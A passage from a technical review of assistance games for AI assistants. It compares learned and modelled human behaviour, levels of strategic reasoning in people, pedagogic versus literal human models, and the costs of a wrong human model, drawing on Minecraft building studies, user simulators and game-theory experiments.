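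| Imitation, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

Assuming natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14 per cent. Picking at random from 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than chance. It gives efficient actions a very high probability, but people often do something else. The imitation models predict best but build too slowly, probably because small errors lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover.

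Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, so the model that predicted best was not the best one for training an assistant. The two models that used no recordings produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose the piKL model fitted to all the data.

This model is closer to H0 than it may seem, because its search assumes that the assistant will do nothing. The model can learn to act for the assistant's benefit only from the recordings. Adding the search to imitation raises the cross entropy by 0.09 when people build alone and by 0.21 when they have an assistant. The increase should be larger with an assistant if people take the assistant into account, but five players are too few to be sure that they do.

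An assistant can still learn a lot from such a human. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. Breaking a wrong block earns reward, so even a person who ignored the assistant would do it. The assistant therefore doesn't need to model the human as a teacher to learn from a correction.

### The test with real players

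For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants with methods like those used to train language models. The first learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool does. They made the second by training the first further to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant. The chosen piKL human model needed 245 actions alone, and 240 and 241 with these assistants. With AssistanceZero it needed 179, and AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house. The imitating assistant had only nine episodes to learn from, so its poor result is little evidence about how well imitation would work with plenty of data. They did not run a comparison with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because raters would find it hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left.

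After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0.

This is good evidence that the whole method works with people who were not in the recordings. It doesn't show how much the learned human model contributed, because AssistanceZero assistants trained on different human models were compared only in simulation.

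### The computation that remains

Learning the human's policy removes the nested beliefs and the search for a matching pair of policies. The assistant's planning problem is still as hard in the worst case as any other POMDP with a fixed human. AssistanceZero finds an approximate best response and gives no bound on how far it is from the exact one. Nobody knows the optimal score in this game, but the human expert's higher rating suggests that the assistant could do better.

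The approximation also takes a lot of training. Each assistant needed 500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about eight million steps. A new human model can change what every action means, so the designer then has to retrain the assistant.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the goal would be a written task that only the user sees. One language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real chats, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would be given the task and the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the user.

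Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested something close to this. They trained a small language model as an assistant through simulated conversations of up to five turns, in which the user model and the judges knew what the user wanted but the assistant didn't. They varied only the user model. One was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model after training on what real people had written to chatbots.

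In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the original assistant 58 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57 per cent of the time. Training with the role-playing user produced no detectable gain over the original (51 per cent). A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly either, but a larger learned model did. This is more direct evidence than the Minecraft study that fitting the human model to data helps, because real people compared assistants that differed only in the user model.

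A role-playing user can nevertheless look realistic in some tests. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) had assistants find out which of 15 products a user wanted. Across three assistants, the success rate was 42 per cent with simulated users and 41 per cent with real ones. But the real users already knew what they wanted, so the comparison doesn't cover people who are still making up their minds. Reinforcement learning with the simulated user raised one model's success rate from 15 to 24 per cent when the initial requests were vague. On an easier set of requests, the trained model reached 27.5 per cent, while people in the assistant's role reached 48 per cent.

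Language also makes planning harder. AssistanceZero's network has an output for every block in every cell, but there is no such list of the things a user might mean. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) objects that existing assistance games can't represent preferences that are open-ended and change over time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals in natural language at all. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes a few possible goals and weighs them against the conversation. Before asking a question, the assistant simulates the user's answer, and it asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort.

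This adds the questions that CLIPS lacked. In the building game, after the human silently places a block at the side, REVOIR would ask about the goal, because asking is worth 1.8, more than acting at once. Now suppose that the human can correct a wrong block for a penalty of 0.3, and the assistant can then move it without loss. The human would need to make this correction one time in three, so acting first is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. That is more than asking is worth, so the assistant should act.

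On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with real users. Its user model is a prompted language model, and Suh and colleagues found that this kind of model did poorly as a training partner.

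### People change when the assistant does

The main objection to learned models is that people's behaviour depends on the assistant they have. Recordings of people working alone, or with a poor assistant, may not predict what they will do with a good one. In the Minecraft data, the imitation model fitted to solo play assigned about 9 per cent less probability to the actions of people who had an assistant than the model fitted to assisted play did. Pooling the two sets of recordings worked better than using either alone, so at this scale the amount of data mattered at least as much as whether it came from assisted play.

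One reply is to record people working with a skilled human in the assistant's role, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in half of their episodes. The recordings then show how people behave with better help than the machine can yet give. But people may trust or instruct a human partner differently than they would a machine.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a user model has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. They tested their assistants with a second user model, fitted to conversations from a different period and with different chatbots. The assistant trained with the learned user scored 82.8 out of 100, and the best of those trained with role-playing users scored 76.8. This is some evidence that the approach can handle differences between existing chatbots, but the people in those conversations had never used the new assistant. The 16 Minecraft players did use the new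 assistant in their study, but they worked with it on only one house each, which gave them little time to form new habits.

Another remedy is to record people with the new assistant and train again. This is iterated best response with real people taking the human's turn. Each round takes time for people to adapt, for new recordings and for new training. The guarantee that the score never falls is lost, because neither the people nor the trained assistant will respond exactly optimally.

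In the office-supplies game, retraining would change nothing, because the assistant trained on people who ignore it is already the optimal one.

In the building game, retraining could stall at 1.6, as the calculation did, because users with no reason to prefer either placement may produce the same recordings as before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the tie by imagining mistakes by the assistant, but a designer who relies on recordings would need a real assistant to make those mistakes with real users.

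Old recordings can also make the assistant less useful. Suppose that people with goal B have learned to start on top every time, but started at the side half the time in the old recordings. If the designer mixes equal amounts of old and new data, the model predicts that they start at the side one time in four. The assistant's belief in A after "side" is then exactly one half, so it has no reason to prefer either reply. The designer has to give the new data more weight or use a model that can tell experienced users from beginners. The imitation models in Minecraft could in principle tell them apart, because they take the player's earlier moves into account.

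A designer could also change the search in the piKL model so that it predicts the assistant's actions instead of assuming that the assistant does nothing. The modelled human would then adapt to a better assistant without new recordings. But the modelled human's policy would again depend on the assistant's, and the designer would have to decide how far ahead people think.

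## How many levels of reasoning people use

Since the 1990s, economists and psychologists have measured how many levels of reasoning people use, mostly in games between strangers. Their results matter for choosing a model of the human, because a model that is quick to compute may still not describe how anyone reasons.

### Guessing what others will guess

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks. If the fraction is 2/3, a player who expects the others to pick at random, with an average of about 50, should guess 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. The guess therefore shows roughly how many steps of reasoning the player took.

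When the fraction was 1/2 or 2/3, nobody guessed 0 in the first round. Almost half of the guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would give, and only 6 to 10 per cent were at three steps or more.

Guessing 0 would also have been a mistake. When the fraction was 1/2, the average first guess was 27, so the best guess was about 13.5, close to the two-step guess of 12.5. Someone who could reason through ten steps but expected the others to stop early would have guessed much the same as someone who could manage only two, so we can't use the guesses to separate people's reasoning ability from their expectations of others.

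Each group played four rounds, and the typical guess fell over time. But when Nagel counted the steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common number stayed at two. People had changed what they expected the group to guess without reasoning more steps ahead.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, extended the idea to other games. In their model, step-0 players choose at random. A player at step k gives the best response to a mixture of players at all the lower steps, in the proportions in which they really occur. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution,

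f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

so a single number τ, the average number of steps, fixes the whole distribution. At τ = 1.5, 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, 13 per cent take three and 7 per cent take more. A two-step player then believes that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent take one step. With a fraction of 2/3, this player guesses 27, where Nagel's two-step player guesses 22.

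Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games of other kinds. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In guessing games, the estimate was 3.7 for game theorists, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students, 1.6 for American high-school students and 1.0 for 20 chief executives. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate.

The model failed in three games where many people chose the equilibrium strategy even though no number of steps leads to it. Camerer and colleagues also mention unpublished data from signalling games, in which one player must infer private information from the other's move. τ was below 1 in these games, perhaps because Bayesian updating uses up working memory that players need for further steps. This estimate is the most relevant of theirs because an assistance game has the same structure, but it is also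 the least documented.

### Depth and noise

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested models of this kind on a much larger set of games. Of 4,900 people recruited online, 4,673 finished. Each person played 20 games with two options per player, facing a new opponent each time and getting no feedback between games. This produced 93,460 decisions across 2,416 games.

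They also trained a neural network to predict people's choices directly from the payoffs, and used it as a benchmark. A theory's completeness is its improvement over random prediction as a percentage of the network's improvement.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step, same noise in every game | 82% |
| Two steps, noise depends on the game | 96% |
| Depth and noise both depend on the game | 97% |

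The noise takes the same form as in a Boltzmann policy, and all the models except the equilibrium model allow for risk aversion. Once the noise could vary between games, letting the depth of reasoning vary too added only one percentage point. Harder games seem to make people less reliable at picking the better option but to have little effect on how many steps of reasoning they take.

Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the payoffs, such as how hard the options are to compare and how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach the equilibrium. In more complex games, people took longer to decide (a correlation of 0.21) and responded less to differences in value. In a follow-up with 500 new games, the 1,008 participants were also less sure of their choices when the games were more complex (0.24). These correlations are modest, but the results are evidence against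 giving a modelled human the same β in every situation.

The two-step model with varying noise also estimates how reliable players expect their opponents to be. Its reliability parameter averaged 9.28 for the player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices the player expected from the opponent. This pattern fits the method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, in which a fairly reliable human anticipates a mistake-prone R1. But the payoffs are on a different scale, so a designer can't use these numbers in the building game.

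The study compares games and provides little evidence about individuals. A two-step model can predict a group's average choices well even if some members take no steps and others take three.

People may use more levels of reasoning when the game is strictly competitive. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, modelled data from an experiment in which people's behaviour was consistent with three levels. Participants believed they were playing against a person, but the experimenters had set the opponent to reason at a fixed level, and participants were slow to work out which. In the group with the simplest opponent, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about 1.5, on the best estimate. If users learn about an assistant this slowly, they may act on a mistaken idea of it for a long time.

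### Listeners who differ in depth

Studies of language are closer to assistance games, because the speaker and listener want the same thing. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, studied how individuals differ. Each participant saw three figures and a message naming one feature of the figure the speaker meant. In one example, the message is "red hat", and both a robot and a green monster wear one. The speaker could have said "green monster" but had no message for "robot", so the better answer is the robot.

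A listener who only checks which figures fit the message has to guess between the robot and the monster. The listener can do better just by assuming that the speaker picks a true message at random. Such a speaker always says "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the monster, so a listener who hears "red hat" gives the robot a probability of 2/3. R1 makes the same kind of inference about H0.

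In the harder trials, the two figures that fit the message have the same number of true descriptions. The listener then has to expect the speaker to choose the most informative one. The earlier example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square is a trial of this kind.

*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports that the 51 listeners in its analysis chose the better answer in 77 per cent of the simple trials and 57 per cent of the harder ones. These averages combine people who guessed in both kinds of trial, people who did well only in the simple ones, and people who did well in both. Franke and Degen found that a model with a mixture of types predicted the data better than one in which everybody reasons to the same depth, especially for listeners. An assistant that assumes the average depth could therefore be wrong about most of its users.

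### When the right answer doesn't show the reasoning

The original test of the Rational Speech Acts model found a high correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. But according to *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, only about 17 per cent of the trials required pragmatic reasoning, and later studies that concentrated on such trials found little evidence of it. Much of the correlation may come from trials in which a literal listener would have given the same answers.

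Even on the right kind of trial, people can reach the answer without thinking about the speaker. With the robot and the monster, a participant could follow the rule "choose the figure that has no other label". *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* warns that high scores may not come from the reasoning the model assumes, and argues for asking participants how they chose. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* proposes that some individual differences come from learning by trial and error.

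Low scores can also understate people's reasoning. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, some participants took a message about red to mean the only object that wasn't red. They never picked the intended answer, although their strategy was no less sophisticated than that of people who did.

The InfoJigsaw data of Khani and colleagues come from the longer exchanges in their game with letters and digits. Players completed 1,680 games, and the analysis kept the 1,259 in which every message used at least one common word. As described earlier, removing the pragmatic level worsened the fit, but only slightly in absolute terms. When the model ranked all possible actions by probability, the person's actual choice came 17th on average, compared with 19th without the pragmatic level.

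A version of the model that used only the latest message predicted the moves slightly better across all games, though it did worse after the third turn. The players' scores did not improve over their ten games, so there is no sign that practice made them reason more deeply.

### Showing and doing

Demonstrations are the closest of these tasks to the one a user performs in front of a robot. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled a person who is just doing a task with a Boltzmann policy. An observer who expects this infers the reward R from a path j by Bayes' rule. A person who is showing the task chooses a path according to what it would teach that observer:

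P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

If the observer would assign probability 0.8 to the true reward after seeing one path and 0.5 after seeing the other, the person showing the task takes the clearer path 62 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 87 per cent at α = 4. This person is therefore the version of H2 who cares only about being understood.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. About half, the "doing" group, had a bonus for reaching the goal. The rest, the "showing" group, had a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. The showing group took one of these clearer routes in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the showing group swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

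In the second experiment, 58 participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. They knew which colours were safe. In the showing condition, another person would learn from watching their path and then apply the lesson to a different grid. Participants in this condition went out of their way to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. The teaching model fitted their paths better than ordinary planning did, even when the planner could be very noisy. Ordinary planning fitted the paths of participants who were just doing the task.

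Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It learned the rewards better from showing than from doing. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed similar teaching data to ask whether it is safer for a robot to assume that the person is teaching or that they are not.

These results are the clearest evidence for H2, but people were told to show, so we can't infer how often a user would start teaching an assistant without being asked. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. A user who doesn't know that the assistant is learning doesn't share that understanding with it, so the same person may act like H0 on one occasion and H2 on another.

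### The levels do not line up

The average of 1.5 steps from strategic games can't be used directly to choose between R1 and R3, because the chain of reasoning starts in a different place in those games than in assistance games.

| Setting | Start of the chain | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing, fraction 2/3 | picks at random | guesses 33 | guesses 22 |
| Speech | listener who only checks what fits | speaker who chooses an informative word | listener who expects this |
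| Assistance game | H0, who does the task well but ignores the assistant | R1 | H2 |

In the building game, H0 acts exactly like a one-step player in the cognitive hierarchy. With goal A, the best response to an assistant that replies at random is to start at the side. With goal B, both placements earn 1 on average, so the player picks at random. H2 is two levels above H0, so it corresponds to a three-step player. At τ = 1.5, 19 per cent of people take three steps or more. If a designer matched H0 with a zero-step player instead, H2 would correspond to a two-step player, and the designer would expect 44 per cent of people to take at least two steps.

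In a competitive game, a player gains by thinking one step further than the opponent. Partners who share a reward instead need compatible levels of reasoning, and a person who reasons more deeply than the assistant predicts may only make their own actions harder for it to interpret.

More steps don't always produce a signal, either. Suppose that everyone in the building game follows the cognitive hierarchy, and the prior probability of goal A is 0.2. A step-0 assistant replies at random. A step-1 assistant learns nothing from a human who chooses at random, and does the opposite of whatever the human does. A person with goal B earns the same from either placement with both assistants, and so with any mixture of them, and therefore chooses at random at every step. Seeing "side" can then never raise a higher-step assistant's belief in A above 1/3, so assistants at every higher step also do the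 opposite of what the human does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's H2 escapes because it expects the assistant to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A step-0 assistant's mistakes don't depend on how serious they would be. So a designer needs to know more than how many levels people use, because the result in this game depends on what sort of mistakes people expect the assistant to make.

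### An experiment that would separate the models

A joint plan and a short chain of reasoning can lead to the same action. The building game distinguishes H2 from the other two models, and the earlier task with a locked door and a key beside the assistant distinguishes joint planning from the other two. In that earlier task, H2 steps towards the key because R1 would misinterpret a step towards the door.

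| Modelled human | Starts at the side with goal B | First step to get the item behind the door |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | 50% | towards the key |
| H2 (βᴿ = 1, βᴴ = 5) | 10% | towards the key |
| Joint planner | 50% | towards the door |

An experimenter could give the same people both tasks, with a program as the partner. With 40 people in the building game, H0 and joint planning predict that about 20 will start at the side, and H2 predicts about four. But some people may simply like to start on top. A control condition in which a coin flip determines where the assistant's block goes would reveal this, because under every model a person with goal B would then have no reason to prefer either placement.

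The experiment would distinguish levels of reasoning more clearly if participants first watched the assistant play. If the assistant always places its block at the side, a person with goal B who predicts its reply will always start on top. Someone who ignores the assistant, or who expects it to complete any sensible plan, will still start at the side half the time. The experimenter should ask participants what they expected only after they have moved, since asking people to predict others sometimes makes them take more steps of reasoning, as Camerer and colleagues note.

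Nobody seems to have run this comparison with an assistant as the partner. The participants in *Showing versus Doing* taught another person, the InfoJigsaw players talked to another person, and the people who rated the CLIPS problems only watched. The pilot by Malik and colleagues came closest, but many of its participants reported behaving similarly with both robots. They may have paid little attention to the difference between the robots, or realised that the same ingredients would inform either robot.

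## What a wrong human model costs

A designer who can't tell whether people will teach the assistant may wrongly choose R1, which learns too little from a person who is teaching, or R3, which reads too much into the actions of a person who isn't. Milli and Dragan ranked these two mistakes by safety and proved that the ranking holds in every game with a shared reward.

### The ranking and its proof

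J(H0, R3) ≤ J(H0, R1) ≤ J(H2, R1) ≤ J(H2, R3)

Each inequality follows from the way the chain defines one of the players:

1. R1 is the best response to H0, so R3 can't score more with H0 than R1 does.
2. H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does, because H2 is a response to R1.
3. R3 is the best response to H2, so R1 can't score more with H2 than R3 does.

A pragmatic assistant paired with a literal human therefore performs worst. A literal assistant does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one, even though its model is right only for the literal human.

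The proof holds even if H2 is irrational in any way, as long as H2 scores at least as high with R1 as H0 does. It also holds if J is the accuracy of the assistant's inference instead of the reward. The same three-line argument applies further up the chain, so R3 is safer than R5 in the same sense. But the assistants have to be exact best responses to H0 and H2, and a real person may match neither.

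### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, in which one group just did the task and the other also taught a learner. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the player points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Milli and Dragan gave the recorded paths to R1 and R3, and each robot selected the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability.

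When simulated humans followed the models exactly, R3 did better than R1 with the pedagogic human, as the theorem requires. With real people, R3 was significantly less accurate with the group who were just doing the task than R1 was with the group who were teaching, which also fits the ranking. But R1 did slightly better than R3 even with the people who were teaching. That difference was not significant, so the data are stronger evidence that R3 gave no benefit than that it did harm.

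Milli and Dragan's explanation is that some of the people in the teaching group weren't teaching. H0 fit 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task better than H2 did, but H2 was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent of the demonstrations followed H2 and the rest followed H0, R3's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while R1's hardly changed.

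They also tried a model in which each person switches between H0 and H2 from one action to the next. An even mix fitted the teaching group best. R3 was 97 per cent accurate with simulated people who all mixed evenly, but when each person had their own mix, its accuracy was again 90 per cent. Individual differences therefore reduced R3's accuracy more than the average departure from H2 did.

This is only part of the explanation, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge, because R3 still beat R1 at 90 per cent in the simulations. The real participants must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and R1 handled these better. These results come from one grid task and one model of teaching.

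Other kinds of wrong model show a similar asymmetry. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simulated people who can give a robot several types of feedback. A robot that wrongly assumed they had chosen the type deliberately had high expected regret. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers robots that misjudge what a person can do. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, and one that underestimates them learns nothing. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests that designers could err on purpose towards the less harmful mistake.

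Learning nothing is safe only if the assistant can then wait or ask. In the building game it has to place a block, so if it learns too little, it acts on its prior.

### The four pairs in the building game

With a prior of 0.2 on goal A, R1 does the opposite of whatever the human does, and R3 always places its block at the side. Perfectly rational humans then earn these averages:

| Human | With R1 | With R3 |
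|---|---|---|
| Literal (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic (H2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 comes from people who want B. Half of them start at the side, where R3 adds another block, so the team earns 0 instead of 2.

For any prior b below 1/3, R1 earns 2(1 − b) with either human. R3 earns 1 + b with a literal human and 2 with a pedagogic one. If a share p of people are pedagogic, R3 averages 1 + b + p(1 − b), and it overtakes R1 when p exceeds

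(1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

The break-even share is one half when b = 0.2. This formula follows by arithmetic from the payoffs that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac published, but they don't state it.

| Prior in A | R1, either human | R3, literal human | R3, pedagogic human | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 78% |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 50% |
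| 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 14% |

Above 1/3, R1 also places its block at the side every time, so the choice between the two assistants makes no difference.

The row for 0.30 shows that the theorem is not enough to justify the advice that Milli and Dragan draw from it. The theorem compares the scores of the two mismatched pairs, and it holds here because 1.30 is below 1.40. But a designer needs to know how much the wrong assistant loses with a given person. Giving R3 to a literal human loses 0.10, while giving R1 to a pedagogic human loses 0.60, so R1 is the riskier choice by this measure. At a prior of 0.20 the two losses are equal, and at 0.05 R1 is much safer.

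So the theorem doesn't settle which assistant to deploy. If 70 per cent of users were pedagogic, as in the group that was asked to teach, R3 would average 1.76 at a prior of 0.2 and beat R1. If only 10 per cent were, as in the group that was just doing the task, R3 would average 1.28 and do worse than R1. Both shares come from a different task, so they only illustrate how much the choice depends on the users.

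### What a person can get the assistant to do

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. At a prior of 0.2, a person who wants A can't get it from R1. With R3, that person gets A by starting at the side, and a person who wants B gets it by starting on top.

This is compatible with the theorem. Milli and Dragan hold the human fixed and compare what H0 earns with each assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask how much a person could earn by adapting, meaning the highest score any human policy reaches with a given assistant. In the building game, this maximum is 1.6 with R1 and 2.0 with R3.

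The theorem's own proof even supports their side in general, provided that H2 is a full best response to R1 and not just an improvement on H0:

max J(H, R1) = J(H2, R1) ≤ J(H2, R3) ≤ max J(H, R3),

where each maximum is over all human policies H. Someone who adapts perfectly to whichever assistant they have never does worse with R3.

In practice, R3's value depends on how long people take to adapt. Suppose a user at a prior of 0.2 ignores R3 for ten tasks and then learns to start on top when they want B. They lose 0.4 per task compared with R1 during the first ten tasks and gain 0.4 per task afterwards, so they are level after 20. At a prior of 0.05, they lose 0.85 per task and later gain only 0.10, so they need another 85 tasks to catch up. R3 therefore makes more sense for a tool that people use every day than for one they use once.

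Averages also don't show which users do worse. With literal humans, R1 earns 0 for everyone who wants A and 2 for everyone who wants B, while R3 earns 2 for those who want A and 1 for those who want B. A designer who cares most about the worst-served users would choose R3 even if nobody adapted.

Milli and Dragan propose making robots easier to teach instead of more pragmatic. Simulations give this some support. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), learners consistently learned faster from a tutor that avoided ambiguous demonstrations, and a pragmatic learner with such a tutor did best. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) found the same advantage for this pairing in simulated robots that stack blocks. But these tutors were programs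 trained to be clear, and better teaching doesn't always help a literal assistant. In the building game at a prior of 0.2, for example, R1 earns 1.6 however well the human teaches.

### A mixture of human types

An assistant can also allow for both kinds of people. If it knows that a share p of users are pedagogic, a person who wants B starts at the side with probability (1 − p)/2, and its belief in A after "side" is

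0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4(1 − p)).

This exceeds one half when p exceeds the break-even share of one half. The mixture therefore makes the assistant behave like whichever of R1 and R3 is better for that population. It can't combine their strengths in a single exchange, because the assistant can give only one reply to "side", and it doesn't correct a bad estimate of p.

A designer with no estimate of p could have the assistant toss a coin whenever it sees "side". It would then average 1.4 with literal humans and 1.8 with pedagogic ones. Each average is 0.2 below that of the better of R1 and R3 for that type of human, whereas choosing the worse one loses 0.4. But people can't predict what this assistant will do, and a person who wants A gets it only half the time.

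On the teaching data, Milli and Dragan gave R3 a mixture model in which people switch between H0 and H2. The mixture predicted the demonstrations far better than either model alone, but it didn't make R3's inferences more accurate.

They show with a small example that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals. In nine observations, people with goal 1 take action x twice and y once, and people with goal 2 take y twice and z four times. One model matches these frequencies. Another matches them except that it wrongly expects people with goal 2 to take y two times in three. The accurate model gives the observed actions four times as much probability. The models differ in what they infer only after y, because x and z each occur with only one goal. If the robot starts with even odds, it stays there after y under the accurate model, but under the inaccurate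 one it gives probability 2/3 to goal 2, which is the true goal in two of the three cases. Over all nine observations, the inaccurate model therefore gives the true goals a higher joint probability, 4/27 compared with 1/8.

The inaccurate model outperforms the accurate one here because the robot's prior is also wrong. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1 in the data, and the accurate model would do better with a prior that reflected this. But a correct prior is not enough when every available model is wrong, because a model can predict well by capturing habits unrelated to the goal, such as how fast someone walks.

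### Working out the type during play

An assistant that works with the same person repeatedly can try to learn how deeply that person reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents built on a language model. An order-0 agent ignores its partner, an order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner, and an order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner. In one game, the two agents choose between two options for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. When the agents remembered only the previous round, pairs whose orders differed by one earned the maximum of 75, and all other pairs earned 0.

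Mu and colleagues then built an agent that predicts its partner's next move at all three orders and counts the errors each order makes. One version always uses the order with the fewest errors. The other, based on the Hedge algorithm, picks an order at random, with a higher probability for orders that have made fewer errors. Both scored between 70 and 75 points with every fixed partner. In a cooking task with a limit of 100 steps, mismatched pairs took 84 to 100 steps and matched pairs took 44 to 51. The adaptive agents took 44 to 58 steps with the fixed partners.

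Adapting is risky when both partners do it at once. Two agents that always trusted the best order so far earned 0 together, while two Hedge agents earned 68. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to Hedge's greater exploration. A user who is getting used to an assistant is adapting too, though a person and a program are less likely to make the same changes at the same time than two copies of the same program. Matching also mattered less when there were three options and the agents chose more randomly, with mismatched pairs earning 41 to 66 points in the version with one round of memory.

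All the partners in these tests were programs, and both agents knew the goal, so each move directly tested the predictions. In an assistance game, an unexpected move may mean that the assistant has misjudged either how the person reasons or what they want.

Suppose that in the building game the person faces a new goal each time, and 20 per cent of the goals are A. H0 starts at the side in 60 per cent of the tasks, and H2 in 20 per cent. The assistant can tell them apart without ever learning a goal, because each start at the side triples the odds of H0 and each start on top halves them. After ten typical tasks with H2, two started at the side and eight on top, even odds become about 28 to 1 in favour of H2.

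But a pedagogic person who wants A 60 per cent of the time also starts at the side in 60 per cent of the tasks. An assistant that relies on its prior of 0.2 would mistake this person for H0 and behave like R1. It would earn 0.8 per task, whereas R3 would earn 2, and more observations would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion. It has to learn the person's goal in some of the tasks, by asking or by watching for corrections, before it can separate their reasoning from their preferences.

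### Assuming less about the human

The simplest hedge is to lower β, so that no single action is strong evidence. In the building game with βᴿ = 1, R3's replies switch directly to R1's once βᴴ in R3's model drops below about 2.7. Lowering β in R1's own model doesn't help a person who wants A, because it moves the belief after "side" from 1/3 back towards the prior.

A lower β also treats every departure from the model as random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people with systematic biases and found that fitting β to them gave lower regret overall than using a default value. For over-optimistic people, fitting β made little difference, and regret rose with the strength of the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that getting just the type of irrationality right led to significantly better inference than assuming noise. Similarly, when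 people teach, their detours carry information that a noisy model discards.

A more selective approach is to lower β only for the actions that look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this on the comparisons that people make between two answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a choice, and β becomes

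β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. Since D depends on the answer the person chose, a careful answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

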